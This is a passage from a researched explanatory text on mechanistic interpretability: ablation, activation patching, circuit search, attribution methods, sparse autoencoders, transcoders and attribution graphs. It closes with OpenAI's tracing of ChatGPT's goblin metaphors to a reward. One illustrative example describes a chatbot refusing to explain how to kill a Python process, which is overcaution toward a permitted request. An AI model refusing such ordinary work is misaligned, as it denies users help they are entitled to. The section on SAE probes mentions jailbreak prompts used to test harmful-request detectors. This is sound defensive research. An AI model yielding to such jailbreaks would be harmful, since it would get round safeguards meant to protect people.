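Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling can give different results. Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 for a true statement, 2 for a false version of the same statement, and 4 on average over a dataset. The midpoint between 8 and 2 is 5, which favours neither answer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all such replacements on one scale, where +1 is the normal value, 0 is the midpoint and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. On this scale, resampling from the false statement gives −1, mean ablation gives −0.33, and zero ablation gives −1.67. Setting this neuron to zero to remove its signal therefore reverses the signal and makes it stronger.

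Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Zero ablation can also put the model in a state unlike any that real text produces. One reason is that models divide the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before computing the logits. Removing a component often shortens the stream, so this rescaling amplifies everything else. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found one attention head where zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even though the head had been raising that logit.

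### Patching one activation

Activation patching usually starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a name:

- Clean prompt: "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to"
- Corrupted prompt: "John and Mary went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of milk to"

The sensible next word is "Mary" for the clean prompt and "John" for the corrupted one. A convenient measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". With made-up numbers, the experiment goes as follows:

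1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. The logit difference is 3.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is −3.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as an attention head's output at the last token, with the saved one. The logit difference is now 1.5.

The normalised effect is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75

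An effect of 0 means that the copied activation changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it fully restored the clean result.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations because it isolates one difference between two prompts. If both prompts are in English and call for a name, patching won't pick out components that deal only with those shared features. But this also limits what it can find. If a researcher replaces "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" in a sentence about which country the person leads, patching will find components that distinguish the two leaders, but not those that make the answer a country.

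The results also depend on the measure used. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so probabilities can make equal contributions look very different. The logit difference avoids this problem, but the corrupted run strongly favours "John", so a patch that merely damages the model and makes it less certain also moves the difference towards "Mary". Checking the two logits separately helps to catch this.

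### Necessity and sufficiency

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary. Suppose a component C produces the right answer from two earlier components, A and B:

| Test | C needs both A and B | C needs only one of them |
|---|---|---|
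| Copy clean A into the corrupted run | No change | Restores the answer |
| Copy corrupted A into the clean run | Breaks the answer | No change |

A researcher who tested in only one direction would miss A in one of these two cases.

A component may also be sufficient to restore the answer even if it did little of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's activation restores the answer because that activation already reflects the head's output. Restoring only the head's output doesn't help if "Peace" is still missing. Path patching can separate these steps by changing only what one component passes to another.

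*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises researchers who describe a successful patch as having found *the* mechanism for a behaviour. The patch shows one way to change the output, but patching other components might work just as well. A successful patch may therefore be enough to suppress a fault, but it doesn't establish what normally causes it.

### Searching for a circuit

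To find a circuit, researchers repeat these tests across many components and keep those that matter. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model often used for such work, has 144 attention heads, so testing each one takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts. Llama 3 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons. Zhang and colleagues note that the compute required grows in proportion to the number of components, so researchers often start with a faster approximation such as attribution patching.

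Testing components separately can miss the ones that matter only in combination. The 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 2¹⁴⁴ possible subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³. At a billion tests per second, trying every subset would take more than 10²⁶ years.

A common shortcut for finding a circuit starts with the whole model and goes through the components in order, permanently removing each one that barely affects the output. This can leave unnecessary parts in the circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example that uses XOR, an operation that outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. In a simplified version, a network applies XOR to three parts. The first part computes the correct answer, and the other two always equal each other, so they cancel out. Removing either of those two alone produces wrong answers, but removing both leaves the answers correct.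 The shortcut therefore keeps all three parts when the first would be enough.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether a better algorithm could solve such problems efficiently. In one version, the algorithm receives an MLP, a single input and a size limit, and must find a circuit within that limit that gives the same output as the whole network on that input, if one exists. The paper proves that this problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

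Finding a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output is also NP-complete, and so is finding a small set to patch. Both problems remain hard even in networks with few layers. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a good approximation in any of the five senses that Adolfi and colleagues considered. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still.

However, these results concern the worst case. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. For a single input, researchers can also translate the search into a standard logic problem that existing programs often handle well in practice. The proofs apply to individual neurons in MLPs, which transformers contain, so they are relevant to searches for circuits of neurons in language models. They don't rule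 out finding a useful circuit in a particular model.

An easier task is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. A researcher can put the neurons in any order and test the first half alone. If that circuit works, the researcher tries fewer neurons, and if it fails, more. Repeating this eventually finds a circuit that works with a certain neuron and fails without it. For 459,000 neurons, about 19 tests are enough. The other neurons in the circuit may still be useless. Adolfi and colleagues argue that methods which remove one component at a time are good at finding circuits of this kind, which would explain why published circuits often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

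### Backup

Suppose a model's output is max(a, b), the larger of two parts, and both parts equal 3. Removing either part alone, by setting it to 0, leaves the output at 3. Each part therefore appears to have no effect, but removing both reduces the output to 0. Testing for sufficiency reveals each part's effect here, because if both parts start at 0, restoring either one brings the output back to 3.

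Something similar happens when GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. Researchers had identified three attention heads, called name movers, that help write the correct name to the output, and eight backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three name movers changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

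Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring each head's effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and looking for heads whose effect grows. In the max(a, b) example, removing b has an effect of 0 while a is present and 3 once a is gone, whereas removing an irrelevant part has no effect either time. Their method ranked a documented backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, so the method was not just finding heads that respond to any disruption. The method requires the researcher to know the main heads already.

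### Self-repair in language models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found backup behaviour beyond GPT-2 small, in a DeepMind model with 7 billion weights. They gave the model the beginnings of factual statements and ablated one attention layer at a time. In their examples, a later attention layer then raised the logit of the model's original prediction more than it had before the ablation. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. It surprised them because the model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might have taught it to compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so ablation would still reveal an important component but make it look much less important.

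Rushing and Nanda tested single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the drop in that logit after resample ablation. If a head contributes 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. This self-repair occurred in many heads, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the loss. Rescaling of the residual stream accounted for perhaps 30 per cent of it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

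Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that most apparent repair comes from components that were already counteracting the ablated one. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 40 per cent of whatever the first adds, so together they add 5 − 2 = 3. Removing the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the output falls by 3 instead of 5. The model seems to have repaired a loss of 2, even though no backup component has switched on.

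They tested this in four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. They changed the signal from these neurons in steps and measured the response of 81 later neurons and other directions. Of these, 68 responded reliably, 52 by opposing the signal and 16 by reinforcing it. The responses roughly followed straight lines, as they should if the opposition is always present. The response of a backup that switched on only after a failure would stay flat and then rise.

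The researchers could also partly predict the strength of these responses from the weights. They compared the direction that the main neurons write to the residual stream with the directions that later components read from it. Components with closer matches tended to respond more strongly (a rank correlation of 0.73), but this measure did not show whether a component would oppose or reinforce the signal.

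This is good evidence for one mechanism, but not yet for a general theory. The researchers selected components whose weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsehood. The straight-line relationships held only between the neurons' normal values and their values for the opposite statement. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern.

### Cancellation

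Removing several components together can also hide causes. Suppose three components contribute +5, −5 and +1 to an output of 1. Removing the first two together leaves the output at 1, so they look irrelevant, but removing only the first changes it to −4 and removing only the second changes it to 6. If the second component contributes −2 on another input, the model outputs 4, while an explanation based on the third component alone still predicts 1.

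In the tiny language model from the earlier section, position signals from two paths similarly cancelled each other. Some attention heads also consistently work against the correct answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit can seem to recover a model's full performance when it includes only half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones. One suggested response is to compare the model's entire output distribution instead of a single logit difference, but this also picks up many changes unrelated to the behaviour being studied.

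### Random and adversarial combinations

A stricter test is to remove many combinations of the components that are irrelevant according to the explanation. In the cancellation example, the first two parts can be kept or removed in four combinations, and two of those combinations change the output. If each trial uses one of the four at random, the chance that ten trials all fail to reveal the problem is 1 in 1,024.

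To detect backups, the test must also remove components that are important according to the explanation. Suppose a model outputs max(a, b), where a and b are both 3, and someone explains the output by a alone. Removing b doesn't reveal the mistake, but when a is set to 0, the explanation predicts an output of 0 and the model still outputs 3.

Testing random combinations of removed components can miss rare failures. If an explanation fails only when 20 particular components are all missing, and each trial removes each component independently with probability one half, only about one trial in a million will reveal the failure. An adversarial test instead searches for the combination that does the most damage.

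Hadad and colleagues went further by applying formal verification, which proves that a property holds across a range of cases, to small image classifiers. For each circuit, they checked whether the output stayed within a chosen tolerance when the activations outside the circuit took any values that a given range of inputs could produce. Depending on the dataset, only 38 to 58 per cent of the circuits found with zero ablation passed, as did 33 to 63 per cent of those found with mean ablation. Searching with the stricter test produced circuits of similar size that always passed. But each search took between three minutes and an hour and a half, compared with less than a second for ordinary ablation, and current verification methods can't handle large language models.

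The objection to adversarial tests is that a strong enough adversary can make even a correct explanation fail. Suppose one component produces a behaviour, and 1,000 others each add or subtract 0.01, half of them in each direction, so that together they contribute nothing. Removing a random half of them typically changes the output by about 0.16, but an adversary can remove all 500 that add and lower it by 5. The explanation then fails the test even though it correctly identifies the cause of the behaviour on ordinary inputs.

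The same difficulty affects the parts that contribute +5 and −5. Separating them exposes a real mistake if they cancel only on the inputs the researcher tested, but creates a situation the model never encounters if they cancel on every real input. Limiting the adversary to activations that real inputs can produce, as Hadad and colleagues do, helps distinguish these cases. But replacing several components with values from different inputs can still produce an unrealistic combination, even if each value is normal on its own.

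The adversary's strength should therefore depend on the purpose of the test. Random removals are a reasonable way to check an explanation of an everyday fault. A claim that no input can trigger some dangerous behaviour needs a stronger test, because an attacker can search for inputs that make many small effects add up.

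## How is an output attributed to inputs and internal features?

An attribution is a score for how much an input or an internal unit contributed to an output. Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each component tested. Attribution methods instead estimate the effects of many components at once, usually from gradients, which developers already calculate when they train a model.

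The phrase "feature attribution" has two meanings. In older research, much of it on image classifiers, features are parts of the input, such as pixels or words. In recent work on language models, they are properties that the network represents in its activations. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to kill a Python process. Attribution to the input might give the word "kill" a high score, while attribution to internal features might show that a feature for violence contributed to the refusal.

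### Scoring the parts of an input

A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when one input changes slightly. The simplest attribution method, gradient times input, multiplies each input by its gradient. If the output is 3x₁ − 2x₂ and the inputs are 4 and 1, the scores are 12 and −2, which add up to the output of 10.

In a neural network, the gradient describes only small changes around the current input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this can go wrong with the function

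f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the function is flat, so its gradient is 0 and gradient times input gives x an attribution of 2 × 0 = 0. But the output is 1, and it would have been 0 if x had been 0, so x should get all the credit.

Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline that stands for missing information, such as a black image or, for text, an embedding of zeros. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies by the total change:

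IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. For a real network, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough for a good approximation.

The scores from integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output, a property called completeness. Two networks that compute the same function also get the same scores, even if their weights differ, so rescaling or reordering neurons without changing the function doesn't affect the scores.

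Sundararajan and colleagues chose an attribution method by its mathematical properties because they found no experiment that could distinguish errors in the method from errors in the model. If a method highlights the leaf under a butterfly in a photo, the method may be wrong, or the classifier may be using the leaf.

But methods with reasonable properties can give different answers. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input. Another method, which changes the inputs one at a time and averages over both orders, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues say the choice between these results is somewhat subjective. Other researchers later found counterexamples to their claims that integrated gradients is the only method with certain properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations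 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) replaced those claims with four new sets of conditions, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution methods by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers and calculating the scores again. Some popular methods highlighted nearly the same parts of the image as before, so their scores could not have explained much about what the classifier had learned.

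Bilodeau and colleagues later proved a more general limit. For reasonably flexible kinds of model, methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds to a change in the input. Linearity means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sum of their separate scores.

When a function has only one input, completeness forces that input's score to equal the difference between the output and the baseline's output. At x = 2, the score is therefore 1 for the function f above, for x/2, and for a function that rises to 2 at x = 1 and falls back to 1 at x = 2. If x then increases slightly, the first function's output stays the same, the second's rises, and the third's may keep falling. We can't determine from the score which of these will happen, but we can find out by running the model again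 with a slightly larger x.

Researchers still use gradient scores, but with less ambitious aims. Zhang and colleagues describe them as a way to rank inputs, neurons or even weights that takes little compute, before testing the top candidates by ablation or patching.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching applies the same idea to activations inside the model. It estimates what activation patching would find:

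estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) · gradient at the old activation

The gradient is that of the chosen measure, such as a logit difference. Two ordinary runs supply the old and new activations. One backward pass, the calculation used in training to find gradients, supplies the gradients for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that DeepMind's Chinchilla model, with 70 billion weights, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so patching each one separately would take 2.7 billion runs.

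The estimate is exact only if the measure changes linearly. Suppose the measure is a², and patching changes a from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, and a changes by 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues found two common reasons why the method misses important components. One is saturated attention. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change to a query or key barely changes this, so the gradient is close to zero. But replacing the whole query could still move the attention elsewhere. They fixed this by recalculating the attention itself and using gradients only for the steps after it.

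The other reason is that a component's direct and indirect effects can cancel. A component might raise the measure by 10 directly and lower it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. A 10 per cent error in the second effect, making it −9.9, would reduce the estimated total to 0.1. To reduce this problem, the researchers repeated the calculation with the gradient through each layer blocked in turn, and averaged the absolute values of the results.

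They recommend testing the highest-ranked components by activation patching to remove false alarms. Patching random groups of the remaining components can help find any that the ranking missed.

The estimates can be rough even when the ranking is useful. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and actual effects for connections between components. The correlation was fairly weak (R² of 0.27), and the estimates were typically about twice as large as the actual effects.

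*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error in attribution patching to how the rest of the network responds to the change. Some earlier corrections used the curvature at the component itself, meaning how fast the gradient changes there. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole downstream computation was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

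Zhang and Wang therefore add half the downstream curvature times the square of the change. For a², the curvature is 2 and the correction is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which raises the estimate from 4 to the correct value of 8. The ratio of the correction to the original estimate indicates how far off that estimate may be. Here the ratio is 4/4 = 1, so the error may be as large as the estimate. A ratio near zero suggests that the estimate is reliable.

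The correction can still miss the effects of large changes. If x falls from 2 to 0 in the function f above, the output falls by 1, but the gradient and the curvature at 2 are both zero, so the estimate and the correction are zero too. Zhang and Wang therefore split large changes into smaller steps. With five steps, they reduced the error on Llama 3.1 8B by up to 82 per cent. They estimate that integrated gradients at that scale takes about 25 days of computation on one graphics processor for each task.

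### Sparse autoencoders

A better estimate of a component's effect doesn't help much if the component is a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated concepts. A researcher might correctly conclude that the neuron caused a refusal and still not know which concept was responsible. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for more meaningful units to score.

An SAE is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For a list of activations a, it computes

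z = ReLU(W_enc·a + b_enc)

a′ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Each number in z shows how strongly one feature is active, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the SAE's own weights to minimise

|a − a′|² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that encourages most features to be inactive, and the researcher chooses its strength, λ. For the pentagon from the earlier section, an ideal SAE would take in two activations and have five features, one for each direction.

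The penalty also makes active features weaker than they should be. Suppose λ = 0.1, and one feature with a direction of length 1 should have a strength of 2. Perfect reconstruction gives a loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Reducing the strength to 1.95 gives a slightly lower loss of 0.05² + 0.1 × 1.95 = 0.1975. Some newer SAEs penalise the number of active features instead of their total strength, so making an active feature slightly weaker no longer reduces the penalty.

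Training an SAE requires no labels, but researchers have to choose the number of features in advance. Google DeepMind, for example, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of the Gemma 2 9B model. After training, researchers work out what a feature means by looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely.

A larger dictionary usually reconstructs activations more accurately, but it can divide a general feature into narrower ones, a problem called feature splitting. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found an example with features from a related method. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", but found no feature that was active on all twelve. The features became more specific as the dictionary grew.

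Sparsity can also make a general feature miss some of the cases it should cover. An SAE could represent New York with two active features, one for American cities and one for New York. But if the New York feature also includes the direction for American cities, it is enough on its own. The general feature may then respond to every American city except New York. Someone using it to check whether a model is representing an American city would get the wrong answer for New York.

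A language model's true features are unknown, so it is hard to tell how many of them an SAE has found. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of those features. Real activations may have a different structure, but the result suggests that plausible labels and low reconstruction error don't prove that an SAE has found the right units.

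### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model but not how the model computes the activations at the next point. Transcoders, which Turner and colleagues used on their tiny language model, describe this computation for MLP layers. Researchers can replace a layer's neurons with the transcoder's features and calculate the virtual weights between features. A transcoder is a new network that imitates the original, whereas parameter decomposition divides up the original weights.

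Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic use cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

z at layer l = JumpReLU(W_enc·residual stream at layer l)

predicted MLP output at layer l = sum of W_dec·z over layers 1 to l

JumpReLU changes values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. Each pair of layers in the second formula has its own W_dec. Training minimises the total squared error across all layers, plus a penalty for active features that levels off as their activations grow.

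Cross-layer transcoders let each feature write to several layers, which avoids long chains of near-identical features passing on the same information. In one comparison, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. But the shorter paths can be misleading. When a model completed an analogy about capital cities, per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, while the cross-layer version did not show this.

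The largest dictionary for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features. On average, 88 were active on each token, and the reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token and an error of about 21.7 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with transcoder features in place of its MLPs. This replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts, chosen from those that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. Errors build up from layer to layer, so the replacement model is too inaccurate to study on its own.

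### An attribution graph, step by step

Attribution graphs correct these errors for one prompt at a time. Working on single prompts also avoids most interference weights. One of the examples from Ameisen and colleagues is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". They build the graph as follows:

1. Run the original model and record its activations, including how much each attention head attends to each token.
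2. Replace the MLPs with transcoder features, and add the remaining error at each layer so that the activations and logits match the original exactly.
3. Hold the attention patterns fixed, along with the numbers that the model divides by when it normalises the residual stream.
4. Calculate the effect of each active feature, input token and error term on every later feature and on the output.
5. Remove the nodes and connections that contribute little to the output.
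6. Label the remaining features and group those that do the same job on this prompt.
7. Change some features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Holding the attention and normalisation fixed in step 3 makes the calculation in step 4 simple. The input to each feature, before its threshold, becomes a plain sum. The contribution of a source s to a target t is

A = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

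The weight between two features includes every direct route between them, through the residual stream and the fixed attention. With made-up numbers, a feature for saying "DAG" might receive 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a feature for starting with D, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from one for A in the middle, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from one for G at the end, and −0.5 from an error term. Its total input is then 3.5.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. The default pruning removes about 90 per cent of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 per cent. For another acronym, pruning left 55 nodes. Grouping similar features shrinks the graph further. For example, three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but they can be grouped because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt.

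The finished graph has three main paths, one each for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". In each path, features for the word promote features for saying its first letter in the right position, which in turn promote "DAG". Other features detect that the model is writing an acronym and that the N is already there. When the researchers reversed the activations of the features for each word, the features for the corresponding letter weakened. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features for "DA".

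The same method showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using several parallel calculations. One path worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while others estimated the size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. A possible explanation is that the size estimate survived and the last digit came from 9 + 9. This explanation is incomplete, because suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

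Tests on addition also showed how unreliable labels can be. When the researchers tested each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they found that they had mislabelled several features by relying on examples from ordinary text. For example, they had labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Labels for features related to refusal can't be corrected this way, because nobody can list every relevant input.

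In companion work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, each graph explained only part of the computation.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". An induction head would have found that token because "Aunt" came before it, but the graph omits this step. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph does not show how the model recognised 1945 as the correct answer.

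Error terms are another gap, since they affect later features but nothing in the graph explains them. When a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled letters, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity causes a fault. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names normally suppress them. If the model invents an answer about someone it knows little about, a researcher needs to explain why the "can't answer" features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin". A researcher with only the faulty prompt would not know which of the millions of inactive features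 to add to the graph.

Adding error terms makes the transcoder's outputs match the original model's, but doesn't guarantee that the two work in the same way. When the researchers made the same changes to both, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew quickly over further layers. The graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. Graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, including ones about misbehaviour, but researchers still need to test these hypotheses on the original model.

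### Attention and current tools

Researchers can also attribute attention to features. A head's score for a pair of positions is the product of a query and a key, and both depend on the features active at their positions. If zᵢ and dᵢ are the strength and direction of a feature at the query's position, and zⱼ and dⱼ are those of a feature at the key's position, the score is approximately

Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ · zⱼ · (dᵢᵀ·W_Qᵀ·W_K·dⱼ)

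The formula leaves out rotary encoding and error terms. It uses the product W_Qᵀ·W_K, whose meaning doesn't depend on how the separate matrices are written. For "Aunt Sally", a large term might link a feature for the current word "Aunt" with a feature that marks "Sally" as following "Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, a 2025 follow-up from Anthropic, developed this approach.

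The difficulty is the number of feature pairs. With 100 active features at each position, a single attention head has 10,000 pairs for every two positions. Several heads may also perform one function together, in which case the scores for any one of them could be misleading.

Researchers outside Anthropic can now build attribution graphs. The open-source package *circuit-tracer* calculates graphs for models that already have transcoders, displays them in a browser, and lets users change features to test an explanation. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma 3 4B, a model that accepts images, but relies on human experts to turn each graph into a circuit.

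That manual work limits how many outputs anyone can investigate. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a way for language models to label and group features. The study covered only 15 reference graphs from one model, and the grouping ignored each feature's layer, position in the prompt and connections to other features, all of which human researchers often use.

### Do learned features beat simple probes?

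In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some test prompts contained jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) that the classifiers had not seen. Others quoted a harmful request but asked only for something harmless, such as repeating it in capitals.

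Classifiers based on up to about 20 SAE features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but worse than an ordinary linear probe on new ones. The researchers had expected them to do better on new prompts, because using only a few features would leave less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. The linear probe ranked a harmful test prompt above a harmless one more than 99.9 per cent of the time, while the best single SAE feature could not even fit the training data properly. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap between the SAE classifiers and the probe.

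The SAEs also lost information. A linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction had a ranking accuracy on the unfamiliar prompts 4 to 5 percentage points lower than one trained on the original activations. Other possible explanations are that harmful intent is not a simple combination of the model's features, or that the SAEs represent accidental patterns as clearly as the real signal.

SAEs did help the team check its data. One feature separated harmful from harmless prompts by detecting question marks, because only the harmless examples included questions. The researchers removed this difference before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study by Kantamneni and colleagues, found that simpler methods could detect such patterns about as well. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers describe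 how promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they looked for stronger methods to compare SAEs with.

SAEs have also done poorly at steering, or changing activations to influence what a model writes. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) reported in *AXBENCH* that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Smith and colleagues cited this and other negative results when they announced that their team would give SAE research lower priority, though they still saw a role for SAEs in investigating mysterious failures.

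Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the probing experiments did not really test SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into understandable features, a classifier restricted to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. A linear probe also learns directly from examples of a chosen concept, while an SAE has to find features without a target concept. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people want to detect harmful intent, so the failure still counted against SAEs, particularly because the gap was large.

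Marks thinks features are most useful when the right training data don't exist. Suppose a classifier guesses people's occupations from their biographies and relies partly on gender. If a developer has no examples that separate gender from occupation, it is hard to train a probe for gender alone. Marks and his colleagues instead picked out features related to gender by hand and removed them. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on the same task. Marks accepts that this makes the experiment less impressive, but he doesn't accept that it refutes the general argument.

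*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) similarly argues that the negative results come from tasks where researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, and that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts nobody has thought of. This makes sense for debugging. A developer who can describe a fault and collect examples of it has good reason to start with a probe, which takes fewer resources and is usually more accurate. Someone who sees only a strange output has no concept to train a probe on, and a list of active features may suggest one. The question-mark feature is an example of such a discovery, although it revealed a fault in the data rather than in the model.

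## How are faults repaired, and can weights be edited directly?

Developers mostly repair a fault by changing the training data or the rewards and then training the model further. This can alter billions of weights, and nobody reads them before or afterwards, but developers do have to work out which part of the training caused the fault.

### A fault traced to a reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless but persistent fault in ChatGPT, which had started putting goblins and gremlins into its metaphors. Its use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1 launched, and such metaphors increased again with GPT-5.4.

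The first clue came from usage data, which showed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, making them about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. OpenAI then compared answers the model had given to the same training tasks, some with the creature words and some without. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with those words higher.

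This reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins also increased without the prompt, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop in which the model's own answers mentioning goblins became examples for later fine-tuning. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so as a stopgap the company added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex, its coding tool.

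OpenAI compared outputs and traced the fault to a reward rather than a weight. The evidence for this cause is good, but OpenAI gives no goblin counts for a model trained entirely after the repair.

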